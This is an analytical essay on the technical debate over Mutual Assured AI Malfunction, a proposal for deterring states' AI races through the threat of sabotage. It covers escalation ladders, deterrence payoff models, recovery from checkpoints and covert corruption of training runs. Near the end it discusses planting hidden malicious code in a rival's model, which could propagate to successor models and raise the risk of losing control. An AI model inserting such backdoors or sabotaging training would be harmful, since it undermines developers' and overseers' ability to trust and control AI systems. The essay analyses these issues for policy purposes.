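# Can Sabotage Deter a Rival's AI Project? Technical Critiques of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

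## The proposal and its claim that AI projects are easy to disable

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states that compete in artificial intelligence. A state can expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to win lasting dominance through AI, and this should deter it from trying. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the idea on 5 March 2025 in a paper called *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

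Superintelligence here means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper also covers keeping AI out of terrorists' hands and keeping American industry competitive, but the debate has focused on MAIM, and much of that debate is technical. If a developer could recover from an attack within a few weeks, the threat of one would do little to deter it. MAIM therefore depends heavily on the delay that sabotage could impose, meaning how much later a project reaches a given capability than it would have without the attack.

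### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers start with weights that produce nonsense, feed the model text and other data, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the weights to reduce it. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Thousands of specialised chips share the calculation and constantly exchange results, so developers prefer to keep them in one building or on one campus. A large training run lasts weeks or months. During the run, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that they can restart from if something breaks.

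Before that run, researchers test ideas in many smaller experiments, and most of what they learn about building better models comes from these. Afterwards, the developer runs copies of the finished model for customers and its own staff. The experiments, the run and the copies all use the same pool of compute, meaning AI chips and the calculations they perform. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called compute "the most important ingredient" of frontier AI in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* (2026).

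Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that American data centres are reaching gigawatt scale and hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year. For comparison, a big gas-fired power station produces one to two gigawatts, as Clark (2025) noted in *Import AI 436* when a startup announced a two-gigawatt cluster.

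Chips are not the only source of progress. A new method that reaches the same result with half the calculations is worth as much as twice the hardware, so people in the field speak of *effective* compute:

effective compute = physical compute × gains in algorithmic efficiency

A hostile state could interfere with this process at several points. It could delay the supply of chips, or damage data centres and their power supply. It could corrupt a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. It could also steal the weights, which would not slow the victim but would shorten its lead over the thief in AI development. Algorithmic knowledge is harder to take away. An attack on data centres would reduce the first factor in the product above but not the second, although researchers who have lost their chips would find new methods more slowly.

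### Why a rival would want to sabotage the project

The strategic argument starts from a dilemma set out in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it and be able to undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. A rival government therefore has reason to stop the project whichever outcome is more likely.

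*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Center for AI Safety researcher Adam Khoja, explains the first half of the dilemma. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers might quickly develop weapons that nobody else can match, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja fear the speed at which such a state could produce one breakthrough after another more than they fear any particular weapon. They think promises of good behaviour would not help much, and give the example of Russia, which would take no comfort from an American assurance that it would use superintelligence only for peaceful ends.

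A state would need a wide lead in capability to threaten its rival. As Oscar Delaney pointed out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), there is no finishing line at which a state that arrives a week early wins everything. The gap between the United States and China is not obviously wide. Chan put Chinese models several months or more behind American ones.

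MAIM is meant above all to deter the *intelligence recursion*, fully autonomous AI research in which AIs design their successors. AI that only assists human researchers does not count. The recursion is also the main candidate for a red line, the act that triggers a response. One reason is the speed at which a lead could grow. Hendrycks and Khoja quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing "a decade's worth of research in a year". At that rate, a leader that started its recursion six months before its rival would make five years' worth of ordinary progress before the rival began. A small lead would become very large, and the rival would have half a year to respond. The other reason is that humans would have little oversight while AIs were redesigning AIs, which would increase the risk of losing control.

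Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, a state disables a project that it regards as an imminent threat before the damage is done, whether or not anyone has attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja compared this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay the proponents published in TIME the week of the launch, suggested that Washington might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres if Beijing pulled ahead of the American laboratories and was close to a recursion. Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin could be expected to do much the same if the positions were reversed. The essay added that Putin has little chance of getting there first. A state that is unlikely to win the race gives up less by wrecking it than one that might win.

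### The escalation ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges a state's options as an escalation ladder, in rising order of severity:

1. espionage, to learn what the rival is building and how far along it is;
2. covert sabotage, which degrades the rival's work without announcing itself;
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the infrastructure around them;
4. physical ("kinetic") strikes on data centres;
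5. broader hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

Everything from the second rung to the fourth is a maiming attack, the paper's term for any attack on a rival's AI project. The line between espionage and maiming is a little blurry. In the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a reader defending the paper suggested that stealing a model's weights arguably counts as maiming, since theft narrows the gap between the two states. At the other extreme, Delaney's list of options includes nuclear weapons.

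The ladder gives a worried government options short of war. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a state to apply the milder measures first, so that its rival learns what the state will not tolerate. But the measures are technically very different. Spoiling one training run in secret and destroying a large share of a country's AI chips both count as "sabotage", yet evidence that a state can do one is very weak evidence that it can do the other.

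### The debate since March 2025

The first substantial response came eight days after the proposal, on 13 March 2025, when Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND published *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, followed on 11 April with *Refining MAIM*. The article by Peter Wildeford and Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also appeared in 2025. On 14 August Jason Ross Arnold published *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that the Center for AI Safety funds and Hendrycks edits. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to all of these critics in the same magazine on 22 September. Delaney then reviewed the literature, including the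 reply, in *Crucial considerations*. In early 2026 Mazarr returned to the subject with *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. A quantitative model of strikes on AI compute, published the same year, estimates the delay they would cause.

### What is and what ought to be

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make two claims about MAIM that are easy to confuse. The descriptive claim is that MAIM is already the default, meaning that the great powers can disable each other's AI projects, have good reason to, and will. The normative claim is that states should preserve this condition and make it more stable, for instance by agreeing on the steps of escalation and by building data centres away from cities.

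Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether MAIM was meant as a description or a recommendation. The commenter under their article conceded that the paper could have been clearer. The proponents' own wording is also inconsistent. They write in the paper's abstract that MAIM "already describes" the situation of the AI superpowers, but in the TIME essay they only "expect it will become the default regime". The head of the CAIS Action Fund, the Center's advocacy arm, called the paper "a call to action", which fits a recommendation better than a description.

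Delaney's review states both claims most neatly. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. His descriptive claim has three steps. China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States gets superintelligence alone, so China attacks, and the United States then backs down because the alternative is a world war. If all three steps hold, the United States does not build superintelligence on its own. His normative claim is that the safest likely path is for the two countries to raise their capabilities slowly and together, each under threat of sabotage by the other, and that well-meaning people should try to bring this about.

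None of the three steps mentions a chip or a data centre, yet the second and third both depend on the attack working. If an attack would delay Washington by only a few weeks, Beijing has little reason to risk a war over it and Washington has little reason to give way.

Technical evidence also affects the two claims differently. If developers learned to train large models across many scattered sites, that would count against the descriptive claim, because the projects would no longer be easy to disable. A supporter of the normative claim could treat the same development as a reason to act. The commenter took roughly this position, arguing that states should work to keep AI projects mutually vulnerable even as the technology changes, and might agree to centralise their compute for that purpose. A critic who shows that sabotage would fail therefore refutes MAIM as a description but only makes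 it harder to recommend as a policy.

### The technical premises

The claim that AI projects are easy to disable depends on four premises. Hendrycks and Khoja stated all of them in some form, but they wrote that AI development is *currently* vulnerable, a qualification that matters because the hardware changes every year.

Frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and developers put much of it in a small number of very large data centres. Whether projects stay this concentrated depends on what future systems need. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that treats the "Threat of Sabotage" as one of several possible regimes, lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities will require large training runs, which could be relatively easy to sabotage. If they don't, the attacker would face a different and probably harder problem.

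Large AI data centres are also exposed. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, they give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground, and security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable state to see inside. *Superintelligence Strategy* advises against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because rivals would easily find its data centres and wreck the project. The research agenda points out that the proposal requires security good enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals but poor enough for rival states to watch and sabotage one another. It is unclear whether AI companies will keep their security within that range.

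The premise is also that replacing what is lost would be slow. Hendrycks and Khoja estimate that powerful states could block the supply chain for the best AI chips "for months or years". The startup in Clark's newsletter planned to begin installing its two-gigawatt cluster in early 2026 and to finish in 2028 or 2029. But that is the time one company needs to fill one new site. A country that loses a site still has its others, along with whatever was already under construction, so it could recover much faster than it could rebuild.

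The last premise, which Hendrycks and Khoja called the most important point, is that defending against all of these weaknesses in the near term would take so much time and effort that the defender would fall behind in the race it was trying to win. On this view, the threat slows a rival even if nobody ever carries it out, because defence takes money and engineers away from research. The premise depends on how large that burden is and on who bears it. A company that answers to its investors and a government that believes its survival is at stake would accept different burdens.

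## What sabotage must achieve for deterrence to hold

A government can know that its AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage and continue them anyway. It might expect to recover from an attack in time to finish first, or it might think that holding back would harm it as much as the attack would. What sabotage must achieve therefore depends on what a state hopes to gain by racing and what it would still have if it didn't race.

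### Denial and punishment

Strategists distinguish two kinds of deterrence. In deterrence by denial, a state discourages an action by making it likely to fail. Arming an ally against invasion is a standard example, because the invader then expects to lose. In deterrence by punishment, a state threatens enough harm to leave the aggressor worse off even if it gets what it wanted. Threatening an invader with economic sanctions is an example.

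MAIM combines deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment. Corrupting a training run or destroying AI chips is denial, because it lowers the chance that a project succeeds. Threats against targets unrelated to AI, at the top of the escalation ladder, are punishment. A missile strike on a data centre does some of both, since it delays the project and the owner loses expensive hardware.

Denial is technically harder than punishment because the attacker has to stop a particular project, whereas a state that wants to punish can pick any target its rival values. But David Abecassis of MIRI, drawing on Mazarr's work on deterrence, wrote that credible denial tends to be more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate. He also thought that denial may not deter anyone unless it makes the project's failure nearly certain.

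### Seven conditions for deterrence

Abecassis drew up a checklist of seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three of them depend at least partly on what sabotage can physically do.

| Condition | Does it depend on what sabotage can physically do? |
|---|---|
| 1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | No |
| 2. The deterring state can monitor the red line | No |
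| 3. The deterring state can communicate the red line clearly | No |
| 4. The deterring state has a credible capability to carry out its threat | Yes: it must be able to reach and disable enough of the project |
| 5. The deterring state has a credible will to carry out its threat | Partly: a short delay may not be worth the risk of war |
| 6. The threatened cost outweighs the rival's potential net gain | Yes: the longer the delay, the less of the gain is left |
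| 7. The rival responds to costs and benefits | No |

A state can have capability without potency (the sixth condition), or the reverse. A cyberattack that reliably spoils a training run demonstrates capability. But if the developer then restarts from a checkpoint and loses only a week, the attack has almost no potency against a government that hopes for lasting dominance.

Whether a state would attack is partly a political question. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warned that eliminating a rival's AI programme might not be feasible. They also found it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They thought war more likely if the rival's AI were evidently in an intelligence explosion, their term for the runaway progress an intelligence recursion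 might produce.

MAIM could also fail on the other conditions even if sabotage worked perfectly. Abecassis regarded the lack of clear red lines that a rival could monitor as MAIM's main problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* noted that the standoff is stable only if both states pass the test.

On the physical conditions, Abecassis concluded that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. A state that believes it is competing for permanent security, or to avoid its own destruction, might well accept a delay. To deter such a state, its rival would probably have to threaten attacks on non-AI assets or even general hostilities. That would move MAIM from deterrence by denial towards deterrence by punishment, and make it much more likely that the two sides lose control of the escalation.

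Part of Abecassis's evidence comes from two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players act as governments and companies in a crisis. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. Abecassis had yet to see espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development. He called this a limited sample. The exercises are also weak evidence about hardware, because their outcomes depend on what the designers and players assume about recovery.

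Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar view in *Against racing to AGI*, but for a different reason. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.) They doubt that deterrence could halt progress permanently, because algorithms and chips keep improving even without large, centralised computing clusters. Developers would eventually be able to surpass today's frontier without big data centres.

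A permanent halt is a very demanding requirement, though. A state that races to be first loses its reason to race if it expects to come second, so sabotage only has to delay its project by more than its lead.

### How long a delay is long enough

Take a state that is six months ahead of its rival. An attack that costs it four months leaves it two months ahead, and one that costs it eight months puts it behind. Its government cannot know in advance which to expect, so it has to weigh the chances. In a simple model, it races if

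P·V + (1 − P)·W − K > S

where

- P is the chance that the delay is shorter than its lead;
- V is the payoff of arriving first;
- W is the payoff if it loses the lead;
- K is the damage it suffers in either case, from wrecked hardware to wider retaliation;
- S is the payoff of restraint.

Solving for P gives the chance of staying ahead above which the state races:

P > (S + K − W) ÷ (V − W)

Aarne and Petrie (2025) used a similar comparison in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* to ask whether states would keep to an agreement that devices on AI chips help to verify or enforce. They listed simplistic utilities, binary outcomes and binary actions among their model's limitations, and all three apply here too.

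Suppose that V is 100, W is 20 and S is 40. These numbers are purely illustrative.

| Damage (K) | The state races if its chance of staying ahead exceeds | To deter it, sabotage must wipe out the lead at least this often |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 31% | 69% |
| 30 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 60 | 100% | 0% |

Denial works by lowering P, the chance that the state stays ahead after an attack, and punishment works by raising K, the damage beyond the delay. If that damage is small (K = 5), the attack must wipe out the lead about seven times in ten to deter the state. If it is heavy (K = 30), a state with an even chance of staying ahead will hold back. At K = 60 the delay no longer matters, because the punishment would deter even a state that was certain to win. A rival that cannot impose a long enough delay can therefore compensate with a heavier penalty. Abecassis worries about this shift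 from denial to punishment.

The result is very sensitive to the value of the prize, V. If V rises from 100 to 1,000 while K stays at 5 and nothing else changes, the state races whenever its chance of winning is above 2.6%, so sabotage would have to succeed more than 97% of the time. To deter a state with an even chance of winning, the punishment, K, would have to be at least 470. If leaders believe world domination is at stake, denial has to be almost perfect or the punishment has to approach the scale of a major war.

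But leaders may not value the prize in proportion to its size. Abecassis noted that governments, like people, are often averse to risk. A high probability of losing a huge investment, or of starting a war, might deter them from a gamble even if its expected payoff is favorable. He also thought that fear of a rival could lead them to take risks they would normally refuse. Nobody has observed a government making this choice, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

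P depends on the lead as much as on the attack. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States. Delaney later counted Chinese attacks as sufficient if they delay American AI by at least six months, which would roughly cancel that lead. He gives the three steps of his descriptive claim probabilities of 70%, 60% and 60%, which multiply to about 25%. The middle figure covers both China's willingness to attack and the effect of the attacks, so readers can't tell from it how likely Delaney thinks an attack is to work once China launches it.

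The model also implies that sabotage deters best when the two states are close, because a short lead is easy to wipe out. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Without sabotage, the temptation to race in that model is strongest when the states are level, because cutting corners on safety could then decide the winner. A credible threat of sabotage would weaken that temptation, but the threat would also matter less in a close race, because a narrow lead is worth little unless an intelligence recursion widens it.

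### Repeated attacks and attacks on both sides

An attacker doesn't have to do all the damage at once. Suppose it strikes every 12 months and each attack costs the project 5 months. The project then makes 7 months of progress a year, and three years of work takes 36 ÷ 7, or about 5.1 years. In general,

calendar time = work × interval ÷ (interval − loss per attack)

The total delay climbs steeply as the time lost to each attack approaches the time between attacks. If the attacker could cause the same five-month loss every six months, the project would advance one month in each half-year, and three years of work would take 18 years. A critic who shows that developers can recover from any one attack in a few months has therefore not shown that sabotage is futile.

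However, the calculation overstates what repeated attacks would achieve, because it assumes that the fifth attack works as well as the first. A developer who has just lost five months will probably look for the weakness and fix it. Covert sabotage might go on for years if nobody traces it, but it is hard to imagine a state launching missiles at another nuclear power every year. An attacker would have less need to repeat a strike on a large share of a country's compute, because the modelled delays run to years.

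MAIM is also supposed to be mutual, and sabotage that delays both sides equally does not change the lead. If the leader needs 24 months to reach some capability and its rival needs 30, and each loses 5 months to sabotage, they reach it after 29 and 35 months, still 6 months apart. To catch up, the rival has to delay the leader by 6 months more than it is delayed itself.

The gap can even widen if both sides keep attacking. If each loses 5 months out of every 12, the leader takes about 41 months and its rival about 51, so a six-month gap grows to ten. The rival is still behind by the same amount of work, but it takes longer to do that work because it is also under attack. The delay that matters in P is therefore the leader's delay minus the delay it inflicts on its rival.

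An even exchange of sabotage only postpones the danger that a rival will dominate, but MAIM is also meant to prevent someone from losing control of a superintelligence, and for that purpose delay is valuable in itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum value deterrence for the reciprocal slowdown they say it causes, which gives researchers more time to work on controlling AI and societies more time to adapt. They might see the sabotage in Abecassis's tabletop exercises as a partial success, though he offers it as evidence against MAIM.

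### Is stopping as costly as being maimed?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised an objection in 2025 that would undermine MAIM even if sabotage always worked. They argued that halting an AI programme carries "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because the state loses the programme either way, so it might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails or never comes.

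In the model, their claim means that S equals W − K. The threshold then falls to zero, so the state races if it has any chance of staying ahead. With W at 20 and K at 5, this requires restraint to be worth only 15, rather than the 40 assumed above. The objection is therefore logically sound, and the dispute is over how much a state keeps when it holds back.

A state that gives up only the intelligence recursion could probably still train models, sell them and use them in its economy and armed forces, and its data centres would be intact. A state that suffers a maiming attack may lose some of this as well, along with the money it spent on the race. The two states lose equally only if restraint means closing the whole programme and sabotage harms nothing else.

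The objection gets stronger as the red line moves earlier. Abecassis wants states to draw it at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute, because rivals could monitor these more easily than a recursion. But a state that accepted such limits would give up much more, and Abecassis acknowledges that they would delay the benefits of AI. States would therefore have the least reason to respect the red lines that are easiest to monitor.

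The value of restraint also depends on what the rival does. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff table, whose numbers only rank the outcomes, each state gets 3 if both hold back, but a state that holds back alone gets 0. Stopping while a rival continues could easily be as bad for a state as having its own project sabotaged, or worse. Rehman and his colleagues' argument is therefore stronger for one state stopping alone than for a mutual halt that each side can verify.

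Hendrycks and Khoja quoted the objection and answered it differently, arguing that MAIM can be useful even if a determined state keeps racing. The cost of defending against sabotage could slow the state down. The threat could also steer it towards safer methods, if rivals reserve their most severe threats for especially dangerous ones such as a recursion. In the model's terms, racing by recursion might be worth 39 after allowing for sabotage, while a slower method that nobody threatens might be worth 45. The state would then keep developing AI but choose the slower method.

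Steering seems the better of the two arguments because it gives a state an option besides stopping or being attacked. But it requires rivals to tell one kind of research from another.

Hardening a project is expensive, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, but it can still make a race more likely if it protects the project well enough. In the earlier illustrative figures, with K at 5, a state with a 30% chance of staying ahead values racing at 39 and restraint at 40, so it narrowly prefers restraint. If it spends 10 on hardening and doubles its chance to 60%, racing is worth 53 and deterrence fails. Much depends on whether hardening takes so long that the state loses its lead in the meantime.

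Hendrycks and Khoja added that a state which hardens its project and refuses all talks would confirm its belligerent intentions, and that its rivals could then consider "sober next steps", which they did not specify. But if hardening has made maiming attacks ineffective, the rivals' remaining options are mostly forms of punishment, which Abecassis expected MAIM to end up relying on. The two sides disagree less about this outcome than about how often it would occur, because Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that, in practice, a state would race at all costs if it expected such a robust response.

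### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Critics have often measured MAIM against nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that make MAD work and looked for each in MAIM. They found four missing: a clear red line, a visible threat, reliable attribution (knowing who did it) and a shared understanding of the rules. They were unsure about the other three: whether the ability to retaliate would survive a first strike, whether retaliation would succeed, and whether states could keep control of the technology.

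Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this is the wrong standard. Because MAIM is preemptive, they argued, a state doesn't need an arsenal that can survive a first strike. Attribution also matters less, because the prospect of sabotage can discourage a developer even if they would never learn who was responsible. They added that MAD has worked even though several of its assumptions have held imperfectly, and that MAIM only has to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a verifiable deterrence regime.

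This is a fair answer on retaliation and attribution, but it doesn't help with red lines or visibility, and it raises the physical demands on sabotage. Nuclear retaliation can inflict unbearable damage even if many missiles fail, whereas preemptive sabotage has to stop a particular project before it finishes. If the sabotage only partly works, the project may still be in the lead.

Mazarr, writing after their reply, thought the comparison showed a more serious problem than a few missing features. In his account, the Cold War stayed stable because each side would always have enough weapons left after a first strike to hit back. MAIM "inverts the true logic" of that arrangement by making the first strike its normal instrument. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by his colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also draws on the Cold War and proposes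 to deter conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient. These arguments don't show that sabotage would fail. If anything, Mazarr's warning is more serious the better sabotage works, because states will be more tempted to strike first if they expect it to succeed.

There is also a formal version of the contrast. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the prize that would justify a nuclear first strike as

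V* = (I + (1 − π)·D) ÷ π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the destruction if it doesn't, and I is the cost of acting. With π at 50% and I at 10 (again, illustrative figures), raising D from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the required prize from 1,020 to 2,020. The more terrible the war, the more a state has to gain before it starts one. In the paper's model of an AGI race, D drops out. A state that waits does nothing to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, so even an enormous D gives it no reason to hold back.

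Roussel and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, pausing is rational for both states if losing control would be harmful enough. The conclusions differ because Roussel and colleagues assume that pausing reduces the risk of catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption* assumes that the danger is the same whether or not a state waits, so the prospect of catastrophe gives states no reason to hold back.

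Even in the bleaker of the two models, a maiming attack can penalize racing, provided that rivals attack only states that race. This would give a state a reason to wait that the shared danger does not. The strength of that reason depends on the damage, and the mildest attacks, which states are most likely to use, may do a developer very little harm.

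## Cyber and covert sabotage of a training run

A state that decided to attack a rival's AI project would probably start with a cyberattack or covert tampering. Delaney ranks cyberattacks on training runs and data centres among the mildest of his maiming attacks, and thinks China is more likely to use them than anything more severe. He notes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, whereas missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside the accepted rules. Hendrycks and Khoja say military cyber commands need little justification to develop attacks on AI data centres, because their job includes preparing to disrupt a rival's technology even when little is at stake. It is much less clear that such attacks would delay the victim long enough to matter.

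Sabotage at this level can stop a run, corrupt it, or damage the equipment it uses. The delay depends heavily on how soon the developer notices.

### Recovering from a checkpoint

To recover, engineers first have to notice that something is wrong. They then look for the last checkpoint from before the fault began, because later ones contain the damage. They repair whatever caused the fault, load the sound checkpoint and repeat the work that followed it. The time lost is roughly

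delay = work since the last sound checkpoint + investigation and repair

Frequent checkpoints defend very well against an attack that simply stops the training run. The engineers know at once, and if they save a checkpoint every six hours, they lose at most six hours of work. Nearly all the delay comes from finding and fixing the cause.

Checkpoints are a poor defence against corruption. Suppose a run is corrupted for three weeks before anyone notices, and the engineers need two more weeks to find and repair the cause. The last sound checkpoint is three weeks old, so the developer loses about five weeks. Saving a checkpoint every ten minutes instead of every day would recover less than a day of that, since every checkpoint from those three weeks would be corrupt too.

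The engineers may not know when the corruption began. If the evidence fits any date in the past six weeks, the cautious choice is to go back all six, which raises the total loss to eight weeks. They could also restart from a likely checkpoint while colleagues investigate. That might cut the loss from five weeks to a little over three, but if the cause is still active, the second attempt will go wrong too.

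The length of the run limits the damage. If a three-month run proves worthless on its last day and the investigation takes two weeks, the developer loses about three and a half months. That is a serious setback, but well short of the six months that Delaney uses as his test of a sufficient attack. The project may lose less time than the run does, because researchers can keep testing ideas in small experiments, possibly on the chips that the run has left idle.

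### How soon would anyone notice?

Critics and proponents disagree about how long corruption could stay hidden. Abecassis points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would plausibly notice interference long before the run ended. Even if they missed the damage at first, they could return to the last good version. He gives no recovery times, though, and rolling back two months of training would delay a project far more than rolling back two days.

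Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that training is unpredictable enough to hide interference. Some runs disappoint without any sabotage, so a developer might blame a sabotaged run's results on bad luck or a bad idea, in which case it would not roll back. It might even abandon a sound method because the sabotage made it look weak, a loss that the formula above does not include.

Both arguments could be right, because small faults are easier to hide than large ones. Imagine that a developer's effective compute doubles every six months, and that sabotage leaves it with a model only as good as a sound run would have produced with less effective compute. The model is then behind schedule by

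delay = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ share of effective compute that remains)

If 90% remains, the delay is about four weeks, which engineers could easily mistake for bad luck. If half remains, the delay is six months, but a shortfall that large would be very hard to overlook. A developer that unknowingly loses 10% on every run stays about four weeks behind schedule rather than falling another four weeks behind each time.

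Damage to equipment is harder to hide. Abecassis doubts that malicious software could reach enough of a country's AI hardware to do more than slow development, because the chips differ physically and different organisations operate them. Operators could probably identify the attack and stop it before it spread far, if necessary by turning off the power. Both sides of the debate cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, as a precedent, but Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. If an attack disabled 11% of a developer's chips for six months and work slowed in proportion, the developer would lose about three weeks.

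But a variety of chips and operators protects a country better than it protects a particular project. A large training run usually uses one kind of chip under one operator, so an attacker targeting only that run would face much less variety. The developer's main protection would then be spare chips elsewhere, which it could reassign from serving customers or running experiments.

### Repeated sabotage

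A state with a six-month lead can absorb one five-week delay, but repeated delays are more serious. The table applies the earlier formula for repeated attacks to a project that would take two years without interference, with one successful attack every six months. The losses are illustrative.

| Loss per attack | Time to finish | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 108 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 5 weeks | 129 weeks | 25 weeks |
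| 8 weeks | 150 weeks | 46 weeks |
| 15 weeks | 246 weeks | 142 weeks |

Interruptions that the developer fixes within a week barely matter, even if they continue for years. If the developer loses five weeks to each successful attack, about five of them would come close to Delaney's six-month test. The fifteen-week row is roughly equivalent to ruining a three-month run twice a year, and it's hard to believe that a developer would let that happen more than once or twice.

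Critics doubt that cyberattacks would keep working once the developer starts to fix its weaknesses. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect large, possibly state-backed projects to be much more secure than today's. They think these projects might also use so many AIs to fix bugs that even a state making the attack a top priority would struggle to get in. They also observe that states with strong cyber forces have carried out rather few very damaging cyberattacks, even in open war. A developer under repeated attack would probably also isolate its training network from the internet, leaving the attacker fewer ways in.

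However, cost, limited staff and the difficulty of integrating a fix can delay its adoption or prevent it altogether, as Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Security Priorities*. Fixing one weakness may also only send the attacker to another. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a wargame in which an AI-driven opponent playing China tried to delay an American mobilisation. When the American team protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed, the opponent went back to attacking ports and opened new campaigns against logistics software. It prioritised gaining time over causing permanent damage. Ports are not AI laboratories, but an attacker trying to sabotage a training run might change targets in the same way.

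The burden of defence is probably the proponents' best argument about the lower rungs. Hendrycks and colleagues contend that security good enough to keep out a superpower would take years to build. If strict security stopped every attack but slowed work by 10%, the two-year project would take about 12 weeks longer, compared with 25 weeks under the five-week attacks. The developer should accept the shorter delay, but its rival would still have delayed it by nearly three months without launching another attack.

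If these figures are right, sabotage slows development but does not halt it, much as it did in the tabletop exercises Abecassis described. He called this dynamic stable. The exercises are weak evidence about recovery times, because those had to be assumed, but somewhat better evidence about behaviour. Players readily turned to covert sabotage, and the prospect of being sabotaged did not persuade them to stop racing.

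A simple model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* points the same way. In a single-round game between the United States and China, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The paper then adds repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, and the possibility of preemptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. The effect of repetition is a little surprising, because in many games the prospect of meeting again makes cooperation easier. The model offers a reason why two states might end up sabotaging each other, but it can't be used to estimate how long an engineering team would need to recover.

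If both states come to regard sabotage as a routine setback in AI development, it will do little to deter either of them. Gekker and colleagues think the United States has made itself vulnerable to this. The US government has not said how it would respond to an attack on a private company's AI systems, so a rival might reasonably conclude that the risk is acceptable.

### Losing trust in the model

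Sabotage can keep a government from using a model as it wants, even if the model works and is finished on schedule. Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be unwilling to trust its own AI in military and strategic roles. It would need AI in those roles to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals, so suspicion alone could prevent it from gaining one.

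Downtime is a poor measure of this loss. If the armed forces spend four months checking a finished model before they will rely on it, the military delay is four months, even though the chips never stopped. Checkpoints may not help much. Engineers who know that a run went wrong in March can return to a copy from February, but a vague claim of tampering gives them no date or symptom to work from, and it's very hard to prove that a model contains no hidden flaw. The safest response might be to retrain it from scratch under tighter security, which could take several months.

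A false claim of sabotage takes almost no effort to make, which gives the victim a reason to doubt it. The victim is more likely to believe the claim if its own security is poor, so lax security can hurt a developer even when nobody has broken in. An attacker who offers proof may help the engineers find the flaw. Quietly weakening a model is also somewhat at odds with undermining trust in it, because the sabotage works only while nobody suspects it. A state could weaken a run first and announce it later, but the announcement would prompt its rival to look for the sabotage.

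Distrust of a model might not stop a government from using it in an intelligence recursion. The government could keep the model away from its weapons but still let it do AI research, where a hidden flaw may seem less dangerous. If the model had in fact been tampered with, it might pass the flaw on to the successors it designed. The attacker would then have delayed its rival's military use of AI but increased the risk of someone losing control of a superintelligence, one of the outcomes MAIM is meant to prevent.

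### Does AI help the attacker or the defender?

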